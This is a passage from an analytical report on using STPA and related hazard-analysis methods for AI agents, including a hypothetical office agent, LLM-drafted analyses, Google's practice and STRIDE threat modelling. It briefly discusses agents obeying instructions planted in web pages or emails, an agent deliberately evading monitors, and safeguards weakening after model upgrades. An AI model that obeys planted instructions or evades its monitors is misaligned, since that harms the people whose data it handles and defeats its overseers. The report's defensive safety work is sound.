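None of these comparisons involved an AI agent. The Stuttgart students received documents describing what each controller does and how it works, but an analyst of the office agent has no such documents for the model or its tasks. The systems in the experiments ranged from train doors to collision avoidance, but they differ much less from each other than from a controller that accepts any request in English.

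STPA's advantage over fault trees and FMEA probably carries over to AI agents. The advantage was greatest where no component had failed but the software did the wrong thing, as when an agent emails salaries to a contractor. But the experiments do not compare STPA with the methods a company would more likely use on an agent, such as threat modelling, red-teaming or a long meeting of experienced staff.

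A better experiment is feasible because an agent is much cheaper to run than an aircraft. Researchers could give teams the same description of the office agent and randomly assign them to STPA, threat modelling or an unstructured discussion, with equal hours for each. The discussion teams would control for the effect of spending a week thinking about the problem. Every team would hand in its predictions before anyone ran the agent. Other staff would then run the agent on several thousand tasks in a simulated office and record everything that went wrong. Judges who did not know which method had produced each prediction would match the predictions to the outcomes.

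The main score would be the share of harmful outcomes each team had predicted, weighted by severity. Researchers would also report the hours each team spent and the number of its predictions that never came true. Some of those predictions would concern real but rare hazards, so researchers should not treat them all as false alarms. They could then give the agent a thirteenth tool, have the teams update their work, and run the agent again.

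The study would need more teams than the Stuttgart experiment had. Suppose scores vary between teams with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the true difference between two methods is 12 points, about the gap between STPA and FMEA in Stuttgart. The study would then need about eleven teams per method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Using several teams per method would also show how far analysts agree about an agent.

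Simulated tasks would not reveal every kind of hazard. If an analysis predicted that managers would delay a shutdown, for example, researchers would have to test that prediction inside a working company, because a log of tool calls would not show the delay.

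## Language models as hazard analysts

The most common answer to the labour problem is to have a language model write the entries. The third and fourth steps of STPA seem well suited to this because the analyst asks the same few questions about every control action. Carlucci and colleagues already had a model draft their 250 scenarios. It remains unclear how good such drafts are and how much work they leave for people.

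### An engineer at both ends

The free software in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* divides the work as follows:

1. An engineer writes the losses and hazards and draws the control diagram.
2. The software sends all of this to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with a few examples, and asks for a certain number of unsafe control actions.
3. The engineer deletes the wrong ones and adds any that are missing.
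4. The software sends the corrected list back and asks for loss scenarios, which the engineer reviews in the same way.

The software stores each loss, hazard and unsafe control action as a Python object linked to the entries it came from. If the office agent's owners dropped a loss from the analysis, a short program could list everything that depended on it. The model can also suggest links. Given 75 pairs of hazards and losses from the handbook, it found every link the handbook records. It also proposed others, and the handbook should have included at least one of them, because exposing a non-patient to radiation can lead to physical injury.

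To test the drafts, the developers had GPT-4o write 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios for the handbook's aircraft brake example. Annotators who knew STPA rated 39 of the unsafe control actions correct and useful, 6 correct but useless, and 5 incorrect. They rated 49 of the 50 scenarios correct and useful.

The score for the scenarios is hard to believe. The prompt included hazards that the handbook gives for other systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about those. The annotators rated all 22 correct and useful, including "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection", which has nothing to do with aircraft brakes. The developers reply that a scenario may lead to a hazard without an unsafe control action, which is true, but the hazard still has to belong to the system being analysed. If the 22 are not counted as useful, the score falls to 27 of 50, or 54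 per cent. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites a similar result from 2024, in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT wrote.

The developers concede that GPT-4o's training data may have included the handbook. Their ratings also cover only what the model wrote, so they don't measure how many hazards it missed.

### 1,159 hazards for a hiking app

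Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, want software developers without safety training to routinely use a light version of STPA. Their example is a chat assistant that recommends hiking trails. With GPT-4o's help, they listed 20 stakeholder groups, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Going from losses to hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

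The model then helped them merge the hazards into 50, while a person supervised how coarsely they were merged. They designed safeguards for three of these: poorly personalised recommendations, a lack of monitoring, and users' inability to withdraw consent. Finally, they took one control action, in which data scientists replace the language model or change its prompts, and looked for unsafe versions of it.

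The 50 hazards also included recommending trails in dangerous conditions, which could get somebody killed. Hong and colleagues were illustrating a method, so they didn't have to pick the worst hazard. But a developer with the same list and only an afternoon to work on it would also have to choose among the hazards. Hong and colleagues write that they "experienced firsthand how quickly the analysis can become unmanageable".

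The part they did complete was useful. Their first safeguard against poor monitoring was a dashboard, but the later steps showed that nothing ensured anyone would look at it, or keep looking after too many false alarms. They then added automatic alerts, a process for removing false alarms, and a monthly check-in with the operator.

### A tool that analyses itself

In both of these pipelines, the model selects which cases to write about, whereas the tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* uses an ordinary program to list them. The model first proposes losses, hazards and a control structure. The program then creates one slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action, and the model must fill each slot with either an unsafe control action or a reason why that type does not apply.

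For the office agent's twelve tools, the program would create 48 slots, one for each combination of tool and type of unsafe control action, and the model could not skip any. But "run a shell command" would get only four slots, with one context in each. The program would guarantee coverage of the four types, but not of the contexts in which a command could be unsafe, which are harder to cover.

Eight automatic checks then look for empty slots, vague constraints, missing confidence levels, standards that are not on a reference list, and claims such as "certification-ready". If a check finds an error, the engineer can still read the draft, but the tool will not produce a PDF or email the report until the engineer corrects the error or records a reason for overriding the check. Most of these checks concern form, so a precise, testable constraint against the wrong danger would pass.

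The tool can also run several models on the same system and compare their entries. It treats two entries as the same if they share enough words:

*J*(*a*, *b*) = number of words in both ÷ number of words in either

The threshold is 0.4, and the tool ignores common words such as "the". Suppose one model writes "agent emails salaries to contractor" and another writes "agent sends payroll details to contractor". The two phrases share two words out of seven, which gives 0.29, so the tool wrongly reports a disagreement. When the developers used a second model to compare meanings instead, the share of matching losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints rose by 43 to 61 percentage points. An engineer who relied on the word count would spend a lot of time on false disagreements.

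The study's main idea is to apply STPA to tools of this kind. The controllers are the language model, the checks, the voting program, the export gate and the engineer. The hazards include an unlogged model call, a report released with known errors, and a system description tampered with to steer the analysis. From these the developers derived 29 rules, 21 for the text of an analysis and 8 for the machinery around it.

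They then had the tool analyse its own description, and a program searched the results for keywords associated with each rule.

| Models | Rules about the text (of 21) | Rules about the machinery (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 12 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 | 8 |

The developers conclude that the models' ability was the limiting factor, and that the stronger pair recovered the rules from the tool's design alone. The second claim is too strong, because the prompt for these runs already contained all 29 rules. The models were not simply copying the rules, though, since analyses of a car's emergency brake with the same rules in the prompt almost never triggered the keywords for the eight machinery rules. The weaker pair even matched more of those eight with no rules in the prompt, averaging 4.7 over three runs, compared with 3.0 when all the rules were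 included.

The number of unsafe control actions varied even more. Given the same instructions, GPT-4o wrote an average of 45 for each of three machines (the emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system), while Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 183. The number also rose from 48 to 80 when the developers lengthened the tool's description of itself from 227 to 490 words without adding any components. An engineer who gets a list of 45 therefore cannot tell whether the system is fairly safe or the model just produced a short list.

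The rules do help with invented content. The developers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as citing a standard that does not exist, and scored the answers from 0 to 2. The 21 rules about text raised the mean score from 1.03 to 1.85, while general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. The developers wrote both the rules and the scoring guide, so some of the gain may reflect their idea of a good answer.

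No practising safety engineer scored any of the analyses. The developers call expert review the most important missing validation and want a qualified reviewer to check for overlooked hazards and wrong severity ratings. The model calls cost tens of dollars in total, so a few days of an expert's time would have been by far the largest expense.

### Complete lists from incomplete parts

Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, do measure omissions, although at an earlier stage. (Fleming also co-wrote the self-analysis study.) They gave models 100 patents and asked for every sensor and every actuator (a part that acts on the physical world). Their method is to ask the question in several ways, merge the answers, and have the model vote on whether each item belongs.

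| Stage, average of four models | Share of real components found | Share of listed components that are right |
|---|---|---|
| One question | 65.6% | 57.3% |
| Four questions, merged | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| Four questions, then four rounds of checking | 81.4% | 73.8% |

In relative terms, the full procedure finds 24 per cent more of the real components than a single question does, and the share of listed components that are correct is 29 per cent higher. A program then combines the components with the ways each could go wrong, which raised the average number of cases per patent from 4 to 111.

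Nobody compared the 111 cases with an expert's analysis, but errors in the component lists must carry over to them. If the rates in the last row hold for both sensors and actuators, and errors in the two lists are independent, the model would find both components of a sensor-actuator combination 0.814² ≈ 66 per cent of the time. The program would therefore omit about a third of the real combinations, even though it works through every combination of the listed components. Only 0.738² ≈ 54 per cent of the combinations it lists would consist of two correct entries. Chen and Fleming attribute most of the wrong entries to duplicates, such as "front radar" and "obstacle detection sensor" for the same device, so many of the excess cases would be repeats.

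They restrict the method to tasks in which one document contains all the relevant information. A patent comes close to meeting this condition, and so does the office agent's tool list, but no document lists the requests that employees will make.

### When drafts are cheap

No published STPA test of a 2026 model appears to report both missed and invented hazards against an expert analysis. The closest recent result concerns HAZOP, the chemical industry's guideword method. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) found that only 19 to 37 per cent of the models' scenarios were semantically valid. The article has a 2025 copyright, so today's models may well do better.

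People would still have to review the model's scenarios, even if its drafts improved. At ten minutes each, reviewing the estimated 860 scenarios for an agent with 24 control actions would take about 143 hours, or three and a half working weeks. Writing them by hand would take 215 hours, so the model would save a third of the time. It would save nothing if it wrote 1,290 scenarios, because reviewing those would also take 215 hours. The self-analysis study found a fourfold difference between models in the number of unsafe control actions, and reviewing four times the 860 scenarios would take 573 hours.

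Ten minutes may also be too short. To judge whether the mail system could receive an old command from a queue, a reviewer has to find out how the queue works. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* describes expert workshops and repeated reviews as a bottleneck that gets worse as systems become more complex. It adds that simple prompts often produce inconsistently structured output, which makes review harder.

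An engineer can save some time by reviewing the unsafe control actions first. The 860 scenarios come from about 75 unsafe control actions, and checking those actions would take 12.5 hours. If the engineer rejected 22 per cent of them, as the annotators did for the aircraft brakes, about 670 scenarios would remain and the total review time would fall to about 124 hours. Following Thomas's advice to look for solutions before refining scenarios should save much more time. But the engineer then has to decide which safeguards to build before reading the full list, and the model's speed helps little with that decision.

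A second model could do some of the reviewing. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 with four people who judged whether an agent had stayed within its safety boundaries in 160 recorded runs. The model agreed with individual people 78.1 per cent of the time, nearly as often as pairs of people agreed with each other (80.0 per cent). However, the two people judging each run agreed on 128 of the runs, and the model disagreed with them on 19 of those. Judging a recorded run is also easier than judging whether an imagined event could happen in a particular company. A model judge would be useful for sorting drafts so that people read the most serious ones first, but a sorting error could leave a serious scenario until last.

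Siddique argues that reviewing a machine's draft can produce a worse analysis than working without one. The draft suggests what counts as a hazard, and checking it takes time that the reviewer could have spent searching for others. Reviewers may also distrust a finding that the model lacks, and managers who see a draft appear in minutes may shorten the schedule. In Siddique's formula, the share of hazards that a model and one reviewer find together is

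*Q* = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *s* × *h*

where *m* is the share the model finds alone, *h* is the share the engineer would find alone, and *s* is how much of the engineer's ability survives these pressures. Siddique sets *m* = 0.65, *h* = 0.85 and *s* = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.10, with one factor for each pressure. The result is 0.68, well below the 0.85 that the engineer would have reached alone. For the reviewed draft to match the engineer, the model would have to find about 84 per cent by itself. (Siddique gives 74 per cent, which does not follow from the formula.)

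Nobody has measured these factors in safety work, as Siddique acknowledges, and 0.10 seems very low. But even if reviewers kept half their ability, *Q* would be only 0.80. The formula also assumes that an engineer working alone would have enough time, which is doubtful for an analysis with 860 scenarios. A company that would otherwise do no analysis would still gain from the draft.

Siddique's preferred remedy for a single analyst is for the engineer to complete an analysis before the model looks for gaps. On similar assumptions, this raises the total to 0.90, but it loses most of the labour saving. As a reasonable compromise for the office agent, the engineer could analyse leaks of confidential information unaided, since those could do the most damage, and start from the model's draft for the rest.

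### Similar models, similar omissions

Suppose the office agent interprets "everybody" in "send everybody the latest figures" as every name on the invitation, including the contractor. If the company uses the same model to analyse the agent, that model may interpret the request the same way. It would then not identify the email as unsafe, and the table would have no entry for it.

Chen and Fleming's figures suggest that such omissions can persist however one phrases the question, because some components are hard for a model to find. If a model had a 65.6 per cent chance of finding each component every time, and its attempts were independent, two questions would find 1 − 0.344² ≈ 88.2 per cent of them, very close to the measured 87.8 per cent. Four questions would find 98.6 per cent, but the measured figure was only 92.1 per cent, so the models missed more than five times as many components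 as expected.

Using models from different companies may not help much either. In the self-analysis study, four models from three companies together matched 17 of the 21 rules about text, the same number Claude Sonnet 4 matched alone. This is weak evidence, since the keyword search may have missed rules that the models expressed in other words, but it suggests that agreement between models is not very reassuring.

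However, a model can name a hazard that it would fail to avoid. Instructions planted in web pages are a well-known problem, and a model that has read about them can list them as a hazard even if it would obey them when working as an agent. Similarly, pilots can describe fatigue accurately and still make mistakes when tired. Shared blind spots are therefore most worrying for mistakes that nobody has written about yet, and a general-purpose agent with new tools is likely to make some of those.

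The best protection is an analyst of a different kind. A person who knows the office would probably remember the contractor. Formal methods are another option. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Formalization and Automation of STPA with Robustness (FASR)* (2025), engineers describe critical parts of a system in a modelling language. Software then translates the description into logic, analyses its robustness and reports unsafe control actions. The software does not misread "everybody" the way a language model might, but it misses whatever the engineers left out of the description. It also needs a formal description, which the office agent lacks, so it would suit the file permissions better than the agent's judgement.

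### Qualifying the analyst

In aviation, engineers may have to show that a software tool is fit for its intended use before they rely on its output, a process called tool qualification. This concern predates language models, and *Tool qualification considerations for tools supporting STPA* (Krauss, Rejzek and Hilbes, 2015) compared how several safety standards address it.

The makers of STPAmaster, a program for managing an STPA, used STPA to derive requirements for the program itself. They presented the results in *Is my STPA tool safe?* (2025), and nothing in the slides indicates that the tool uses a language model. They started from DO-330, the aviation standard for tool qualification, which depends on well-defined requirements but gives no guidance on how to find them. Their analysis of the tool's architecture produced 67 unsafe control actions and 268 loss scenarios, and their analysis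 of users' interaction with the tool produced 102 unsafe control actions and 408 loss scenarios. From these they derived more than 200 software requirements. They describe the tool as ready to be qualified, not as already qualified.

Both analyses have exactly four scenarios for each unsafe control action, as they would if a team wrote one for each of Thomas's four classes. Reviewing all 676 scenarios at ten minutes each would take about 113 hours. That is a lot of review time for a program that, according to *STPAmaster Lite* (Lališ, 2024), competes with pen and paper and Microsoft Office.

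A language model would be much harder to qualify. Siddique points out that existing rules cover whether a tool works correctly and predictably. Under those rules, a plausible list that omits the worst hazard would not count as a malfunction. A model's output can also vary between runs. In the self-analysis study, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the same 128 unsafe control actions every time, but Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 253 with a standard deviation of about 17. The supplier of a hosted model can change it without notice. The study's tool records the model, the settings and a fingerprint of every prompt and answer so that an auditor can at least detect a change.

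The stakes are higher if a model also writes the argument that the system is safe. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, by Graydon and Lehman of NASA (2025), investigates whether there is "any science behind the buzz" about such uses. According to Parasoft, which sells testing software, the report cautioned against them. The caution is relevant to Mylius's plan to build a safety case directly from an STPA, because a company could have one model draft the hazards, the scenarios and the argument that the safeguards deal with them. A hazard missing from the first draft would then be missing from all three documents, and an assessor could not detect the omission by comparing them.

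## Use in industry and the cost of frequent change

In the experiments, the systems stayed the same while people analysed them, which is rare in industry. Google's software services change constantly, and its engineers have used STPA on them since 2020, according to *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025). The engineers' experience is the nearest thing to a field test of STPA on agents, though most of the accounts come from people who want others to adopt the method.

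### Google's pilot and what followed

The first account, *STPA at Google* by Falzone and Thomas (2021), covers the pilot that Mylius cites, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. The engineers themselves estimated that finding the defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, assuming somebody had fixed them in time. Their estimate also doesn't show what the same two people would have found in five months with Google's usual reviews. But the pilot shows that a very small team can use STPA to find serious defects in a large software service.

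In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, published by the computing association USENIX, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) illustrate the kind of defect they mean with a 2021 outage. One Google program reduces a service's quota of computing resources if the service consistently uses less than its quota. Reducing the quota below what the service needs is an unsafe control action. The program relies on a complicated calculation of how much the service uses, and if the result is too low, it will cut the quota even though it is working as designed. This happened to a critical service. The program delayed the cut for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but nobody was notified, and the outage followed. Falzone and Treynor Sloss do not say that the analysis came before the outage, so the case illustrates the method but does not test whether it can find such defects in advance.

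Falzone and Treynor Sloss also report that STPA found hundreds of scenarios in some of Google's most complex systems, and that each analysis took "engineer-weeks". In Google's podcast *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein describes a smaller case, a planned program that would copy road closures from an outside supplier to Google Maps. The program would compare each new file of closures with the previous file and add whatever was new. If it failed to add a closure and the next file listed the same closure, the comparison would show no difference and the closure would never reach the map. In STPA's terms, the program's process model treats the previous file as a copy of the map.

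Engineers found three such gaps in the first 90 minutes and seven design flaws in about 27 hours of combined work by five people. That total included the repairs, which only required rewriting a design document because nobody had written any code yet. Klein and colleagues, who put the total at 26 hours, estimate that the same flaws would have taken months to fix once the program was running.

The team examined only about a fifth of the control diagram. Klein says that Google's engineers usually do "20% of an STPA", because by then they have found so much that they rarely have time for the rest. Snover, who was also at Google, says this deliberately departs from the MIT version, whose users design nuclear plants and have to deal with every problem. Examining part of the diagram is a sensible way to improve a product, but it is much less useful to someone who has to argue that an agent will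 not leak salaries, because nobody knows whether the other four-fifths contains a worse problem.

STPA has been harder to spread among Google's staff than these results would suggest. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus reports that about half the people who registered for a three-day workshop turned up, and that most attendees did not go on to try STPA on their own systems. An earlier two-day course covered only the control diagram, and its participants struggled to choose the right level of detail. So Google still relies on a few experts, which matters if every change to a system needs one of them. On its overview page, Google says it is still "exploring" the accident model behind STPA.

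None of these accounts analyses an AI agent. Falzone and Treynor Sloss mention AI only as one more thing that makes Google's systems hard to understand. The closest case is MIT PSAS's *STPA for program management* (2025), a presentation about a programme, apparently at Google, that selects material for training staff on generative AI. Its controllers are managers, a team of curators and representatives of the company's divisions, and no AI system appears on the diagram.

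The difference matters because, in ordinary software, each STPA scenario leads engineers to the lines of code that make the unsafe decision. Holthaus tells engineers that this narrows their search from millions of lines to a few hundred. A scenario in which the office agent emails salaries to a contractor leads instead to a language model, which has no such lines to correct. The parts of Google's experience that do carry over concern feedback. Holthaus and his colleagues often found that designers had thought hard about a program's commands but little about what information the program, or the people in charge of it, would receive. An office agent has the same flaw if the employee using it sees only the agent's own report.

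### Four changes to the office agent

Critics of STPA object that models, instructions, tools and permissions change faster than anyone can finish an analysis. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the median time a model stays in the lead at about seven weeks in 2026. At that rate, the lead would have changed hands about three times during Google's five-month pilot.

The figure is only a rough measure of the pace of change. A company does not replace its agent's model whenever a competitor's model takes the lead, and it can often keep one version for a long time. But an administrator can edit the agent's instructions several times a day, even when no new model has been released. A change of leader also does not indicate how differently the new model behaves.

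An analysis can also take less work than its duration suggests. The analysis of the training programme took about four months, but only because three people met for an hour a week. The work came to about 50 hours in all, which a team in a hurry could fit into two weeks.

The amount of work a change requires depends on which parts of the analysis it invalidates. Four changes to the office agent show how much this varies.

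| Change | Losses and hazards | Control diagram | Unsafe control actions | Loss scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new model | Stay valid | Looks the same | Stay valid | All those about the agent's decisions reopen |
| A tool that pays invoices | Need a new loss and hazard | Needs a new arrow | Need new entries, and some old ones get worse | Need new ones, including combinations with old tools |
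| A network connection for the shell | Stay valid | Looks the same | Stay valid at a high level | Those that the old limit ruled out return |
| An edited instruction | Usually stay valid | Looks the same | May need new contexts | Potentially all those about the agent's decisions reopen |

When the agent's model is replaced, emailing salaries to a contractor is still unsafe, but the analyst has to reconsider why the agent might do it. Of the 192 scenarios in a minimal analysis of the twelve tools, 48 concern the agent's own decisions. Rereading them at fifteen minutes each would take 12 hours. Testing would probably take more work, because any evidence that the agent handles these cases well came from the old model.

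Of the four changes, only the invoice tool forces the analyst to redraw the diagram. It adds a loss, since the office can now lose money. At the ratios in the STPA by Carlucci and colleagues, one more control action adds about three unsafe control actions and 36 scenarios, or nine hours of work. The invoice tool also changes old entries. An error in a spreadsheet used to leave people with wrong figures, and now it can send money to the wrong account. An email from a stranger can contain a false invoice.

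Changing the shell's network connection carries the greatest hidden risk. Because the shell was disconnected, the engineers dropped every scenario in which it sends a file to a stranger, without writing those scenarios out. When an administrator later reconnects the shell so that the agent can install software, all of them become possible again. A later reader can't tell that the disconnection mattered unless the engineers recorded it as their reason for dropping the scenarios. The top-down approach that keeps an STPA small therefore also makes it more dependent on a few assumptions, any of which one administrator can undo in a minute.

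The last change is a single sentence in the agent's standing instructions: "Keep everyone affected by a change informed." It reduces the risk that attendees miss a moved meeting but increases the risk that the agent reveals why the meeting moved. An analyst could add a context for that conflict, but cannot tell from the sentence how else it will affect the model's behavior. A cautious analyst would therefore treat the edit like a new model and reopen the same 48 scenarios. Few companies would do that for one sentence, and at many companies the analyst would never hear about the edit.

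### What an update costs

One reply to the objection is that traceability should make updates easier, as Mylius expects. Traceability links work well for the invoice tool, where they show which control actions the change affects and, if the company built its safety case from the STPA, which claims it has to revise. They help less with a new model because they connect the agent to a large share of the scenarios, so they barely narrow the search. How much they help with the shell depends on whether anyone linked the dropped scenarios to the missing connection.

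His other reply is that much of an analysis is reusable, and the table supports this for the upper layers. The three original hazards still apply after all four changes, as does a mail server rule that blocks confidential files addressed to outsiders. Most of what goes out of date is the explanation of how the agent might cause a hazard. A company that has put its effort into constraints at the boundary therefore loses less of its analysis with each change than one that relies on knowing how its current model behaves.

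No published study appears to measure how long it takes to update an STPA. Mylius expects traceable links to save time, as do Leveson and Thomas, but none of them estimates how many hours. Google's figures of 27 hours, 50 hours and several engineer-weeks are all for first analyses. If a complete analysis took three engineer-weeks, repeating it from scratch every seven weeks would take 43 per cent of one engineer's time. A company that builds agents could easily spare that time, but a small office that only uses one could not. The builder's concern is whether a 12-hour update would find what a fresh analysis would.

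The next time a company changes models, it could test whether traceability saves time by having one team update the old analysis by following its links while another team starts from scratch. If the first team found nearly as many serious scenarios in a fraction of the time, the claim about traceability would have real support.

### Watching the assumptions

Another reply is that analysts can record the assumptions their conclusions depend on, and the company can check these while the agent is running. For the office agent, the assumptions might include that the shell has no network connection, that the directory marks contractors as outsiders, and that the model does not follow instructions in web pages. A program can check the first every hour. The second needs an occasional comparison with the personnel records. The third needs repeated tests because no setting shows whether it is true.

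Such tests could follow the model of chaos engineering, in which engineers disturb a live system, for example by switching off a server, to see whether it keeps working. *The intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (MIT PSAS, 2026), a presentation by a Google engineer, combines this method with STPA. The principles of chaos engineering include stating a hypothesis about normal behaviour, varying real-world events, and automating the experiments so that they run continuously. A company could test the office agent this way by regularly sending it a harmless email with a planted instruction and alerting somebody if the agent obeys. The experiments would come from the scenarios identified in STPA's fourth step.

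The quota outage shows how this reply could fail. Holthaus describes what seems to be the same case and says the cut came after a 30-day delay. There were signs during that time that the cut was coming, but no engineer was watching them. An alarm about a broken assumption therefore needs to go to a named person with the authority to stop the agent.

People also cannot monitor an assumption they have not noticed making. The designers of the road-closure program did not write down their assumption that the previous file matched the map, because it had not occurred to them that the two might differ. STPA exposed that assumption before the program existed, which is a point in its favour. However, the office agent will make some of its assumptions during a task, long after the analysts have finished their list.

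### Systems that change themselves

Engineers already build machines that alter their own settings or structure while running. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) adapts STPA for these machines. It divides such a system into a managed part, which does the work, and a managing part, which changes the managed part. The managing part has one component to monitor the managed part, one to analyse whether it needs to change, one to plan the change, and one to carry it out. All four share a store of knowledge, which the paper treats as a common process model.

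Their main addition to STPA is a step after the control diagram, in which the analyst classifies each adaptation by how it affects safety. This classification determines which questions the analyst must ask in the third and fourth steps.

| Type | What the managing part does | What the analyst must ask | A parallel in the office agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Changes nothing that affects safety | Could the measuring or changing itself interfere with a safety function? | Choosing a font for reports |
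| I | Picks from options that are safe in all conditions | How could it apply an option outside the list? | Choosing among approved message templates |
| II | Picks from options that are safe under stated conditions | How could it misjudge the conditions, or learn of a change too late? | Sharing a folder if the directory lists everyone as staff |
| III | Creates options that nobody could check beforehand | How could the fail-safe come late or not at all, and how could its goals conflict or go out of date? | Writing a script and scheduling it |

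Diemert and Weber tried the method on three systems. They found 8 unsafe control actions and 12 scenarios for a water heater that picks its control settings from a fixed list (Type II), 29 and 33 for a network of wireless sensors (Type III), and 45 and 60 for an underwater vehicle (also Type III). These numbers are manageable, but Diemert and Weber deliberately wrote only one or two scenarios for each unsafe control action, and they concentrated on the adaptive parts of each system.

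The underwater vehicle shows how a design-time analysis can deal with options that do not exist yet. The vehicle works out new combinations of speed and sensor settings during a mission, and the analysts studied the loop that produces and checks these combinations rather than trying to list them. One of their scenarios covers any number of particular speeds. In it, a sensor slows down and the vehicle's knowledge of how speed affects accuracy is wrong, so the vehicle picks a speed at which the sensor records false data.

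The vehicle also verifies each new combination with a mathematical model before using it, which is possible because speeds and sensor rates are numbers. Nobody has a comparable check for a script that the office agent has just written in response to an English request. For Type III, then, the method leaves the evaluation of each option to a program that runs during operation. It helps the analyst examine how that program could fail, but does not provide the program.

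The method also relies on dividing the system into four components, whereas a language model may monitor, analyse and plan in a single pass. Diemert and Weber did not test whether different analysts would get the same results, or whether their version finds more than ordinary STPA. They describe it as a design-time method and leave analysis during operation to future work.

The idea may be more useful when applied to a company's procedure for changing its agent, which is also a managing system. People notice that a new model is available, test it and decide whether to use it, and an administrator installs it. An analyst can ask what would happen if the administrator installed the model before the tests had finished, or if the tests covered last year's tools. The answers stay valid through many changes of model because they concern the procedure. This is probably the best response to the objection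 about frequent change, though it works only if every change goes through the procedure, including one-sentence edits.

### Safeguards that loosen together

Carlucci and colleagues supplemented their STPA with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which looks for harm that arises when everyone does their job acceptably and nothing fails. The analyst describes work as a set of functions and asks how ordinary variation in one affects the others. In their model of a coding agent inside an AI company, the six functions are assigning work (done by a developer), writing code (the agent), deciding whether to accept the code (reviewers and automated checks), looking for suspicious behaviour (a monitoring team), providing computing infrastructure, and setting policies and permissions.

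Two of the patterns they found concern change. In the first, the company upgrades the model and the agent's behaviour changes suddenly, but the monitoring still uses thresholds that suited the old model. The company may make this worse by giving its own staff the new model before it has finished the tests or built new monitors.

The second pattern develops slowly, over weeks and months. Exceptions to the permission rules pile up, staff delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and the review requirements stay the same while the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but they all respond to the same pressures, such as the wish to get work done and weariness with false alarms, so they reduce safety at the same time.

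The effect can be much larger than any one decision suggests. If three independent safeguards each miss 10 per cent of harmful changes, together they let through 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. If each one loosens until it misses 20 per cent, 8 in 1,000 get through. If the safeguards also come to miss the same cases, as Carlucci and colleagues fear, the figure could approach 200 in 1,000, though inspecting any single safeguard would show only that its misses had doubled.

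A third pattern is also gradual. The agent reads the company's code before it writes more, and reviewers compare new code with old. As the agent's code accumulates, its habits become part of the standard that people and automated tests apply to its work.

STPA can identify these dangers. The same paper's STPA includes the hazard that safeguards do not match the model's real abilities, and a constraint that the system must detect such a mismatch and then strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. But an analyst who does STPA only once judges the safeguards as they are at the time. Swapping the model changes none of the boxes or arrows in the diagram, so an engineer who checks only whether the diagram is still correct will find nothing to update.

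Gradual loosening is difficult for a different reason. In the third step, analysts judge whether a particular command is unsafe in a particular context, and deleting one useless monitoring rule is usually safe. The danger comes from many such decisions by different people. Even regular updates to the analysis can miss this danger if each one compares the system only with the previous version, because every change is small. The engineers would have to compare it with the version for which they first judged the safeguards adequate.

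The evidence for these patterns is still limited. FRAM is meant for observing how people really work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents about how the work is supposed to be done. A language model suggested some of the candidate patterns, and the team discarded two others as unrealistic or as ordinary software maintenance. FRAM also assumes that people and machines are doing their best, so it would not cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors. It normally treats technology as steady too, and the team had to override that assumption for AI.

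These patterns are easy to look for. Carlucci and colleagues propose that companies track the number and age of permission exceptions, how long someone takes to intervene after an alert, and the amount of agent-written code per reviewer. They suggest publishing only summaries of these figures and giving the details to an auditor in confidence, because an attacker could use them. For the office agent, an administrator could start by counting the exceptions in force each month and comparing that count with the one from the day the analysis was finished.

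## What threat modelling, red-teaming and the incidents of 2026 show about its contribution

A company with an AI agent usually has security staff who model threats, and it may also pay a red team to attack the agent. STPA is worth its cost to such a company only if it finds dangers that these people would miss or find too late.

### How a security team would examine the office agent

Many security teams start with STRIDE, a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg wrote as engineers at Microsoft in 1999. The letters stand for six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action when no record proves it), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights that nobody granted). The analyst diagrams how data moves through the system, marks where it passes from less trusted parts to more trusted ones,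 and checks each element for the threats that apply to it.

In a common version of the method, all six threats apply to a program, three to a data store or a flow of data, and two to an outside party. The office agent and its twelve tools make 13 programs. There are four data stores (mail, calendar, files and contacts), 24 flows (a call and a result for each tool) and three outside parties (the employee, the administrator and everyone who writes to the office). The number of checks is

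13 × 6 + 4 × 3 + 24 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 168

The shell accounts for 12 of these, six for the program itself and six for its two flows. That number stays the same however many commands the shell accepts, so open-ended tools are as awkward to analyse with STRIDE as with STPA.

STRIDE is much older than language models, but in December 2025 OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, issued a list of ten risks specific to agents. The list includes attackers taking over an agent's goal, misuse of tools, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, and people trusting an agent too much. It also includes cascading failures and rogue agents, neither of which requires an outside attacker.

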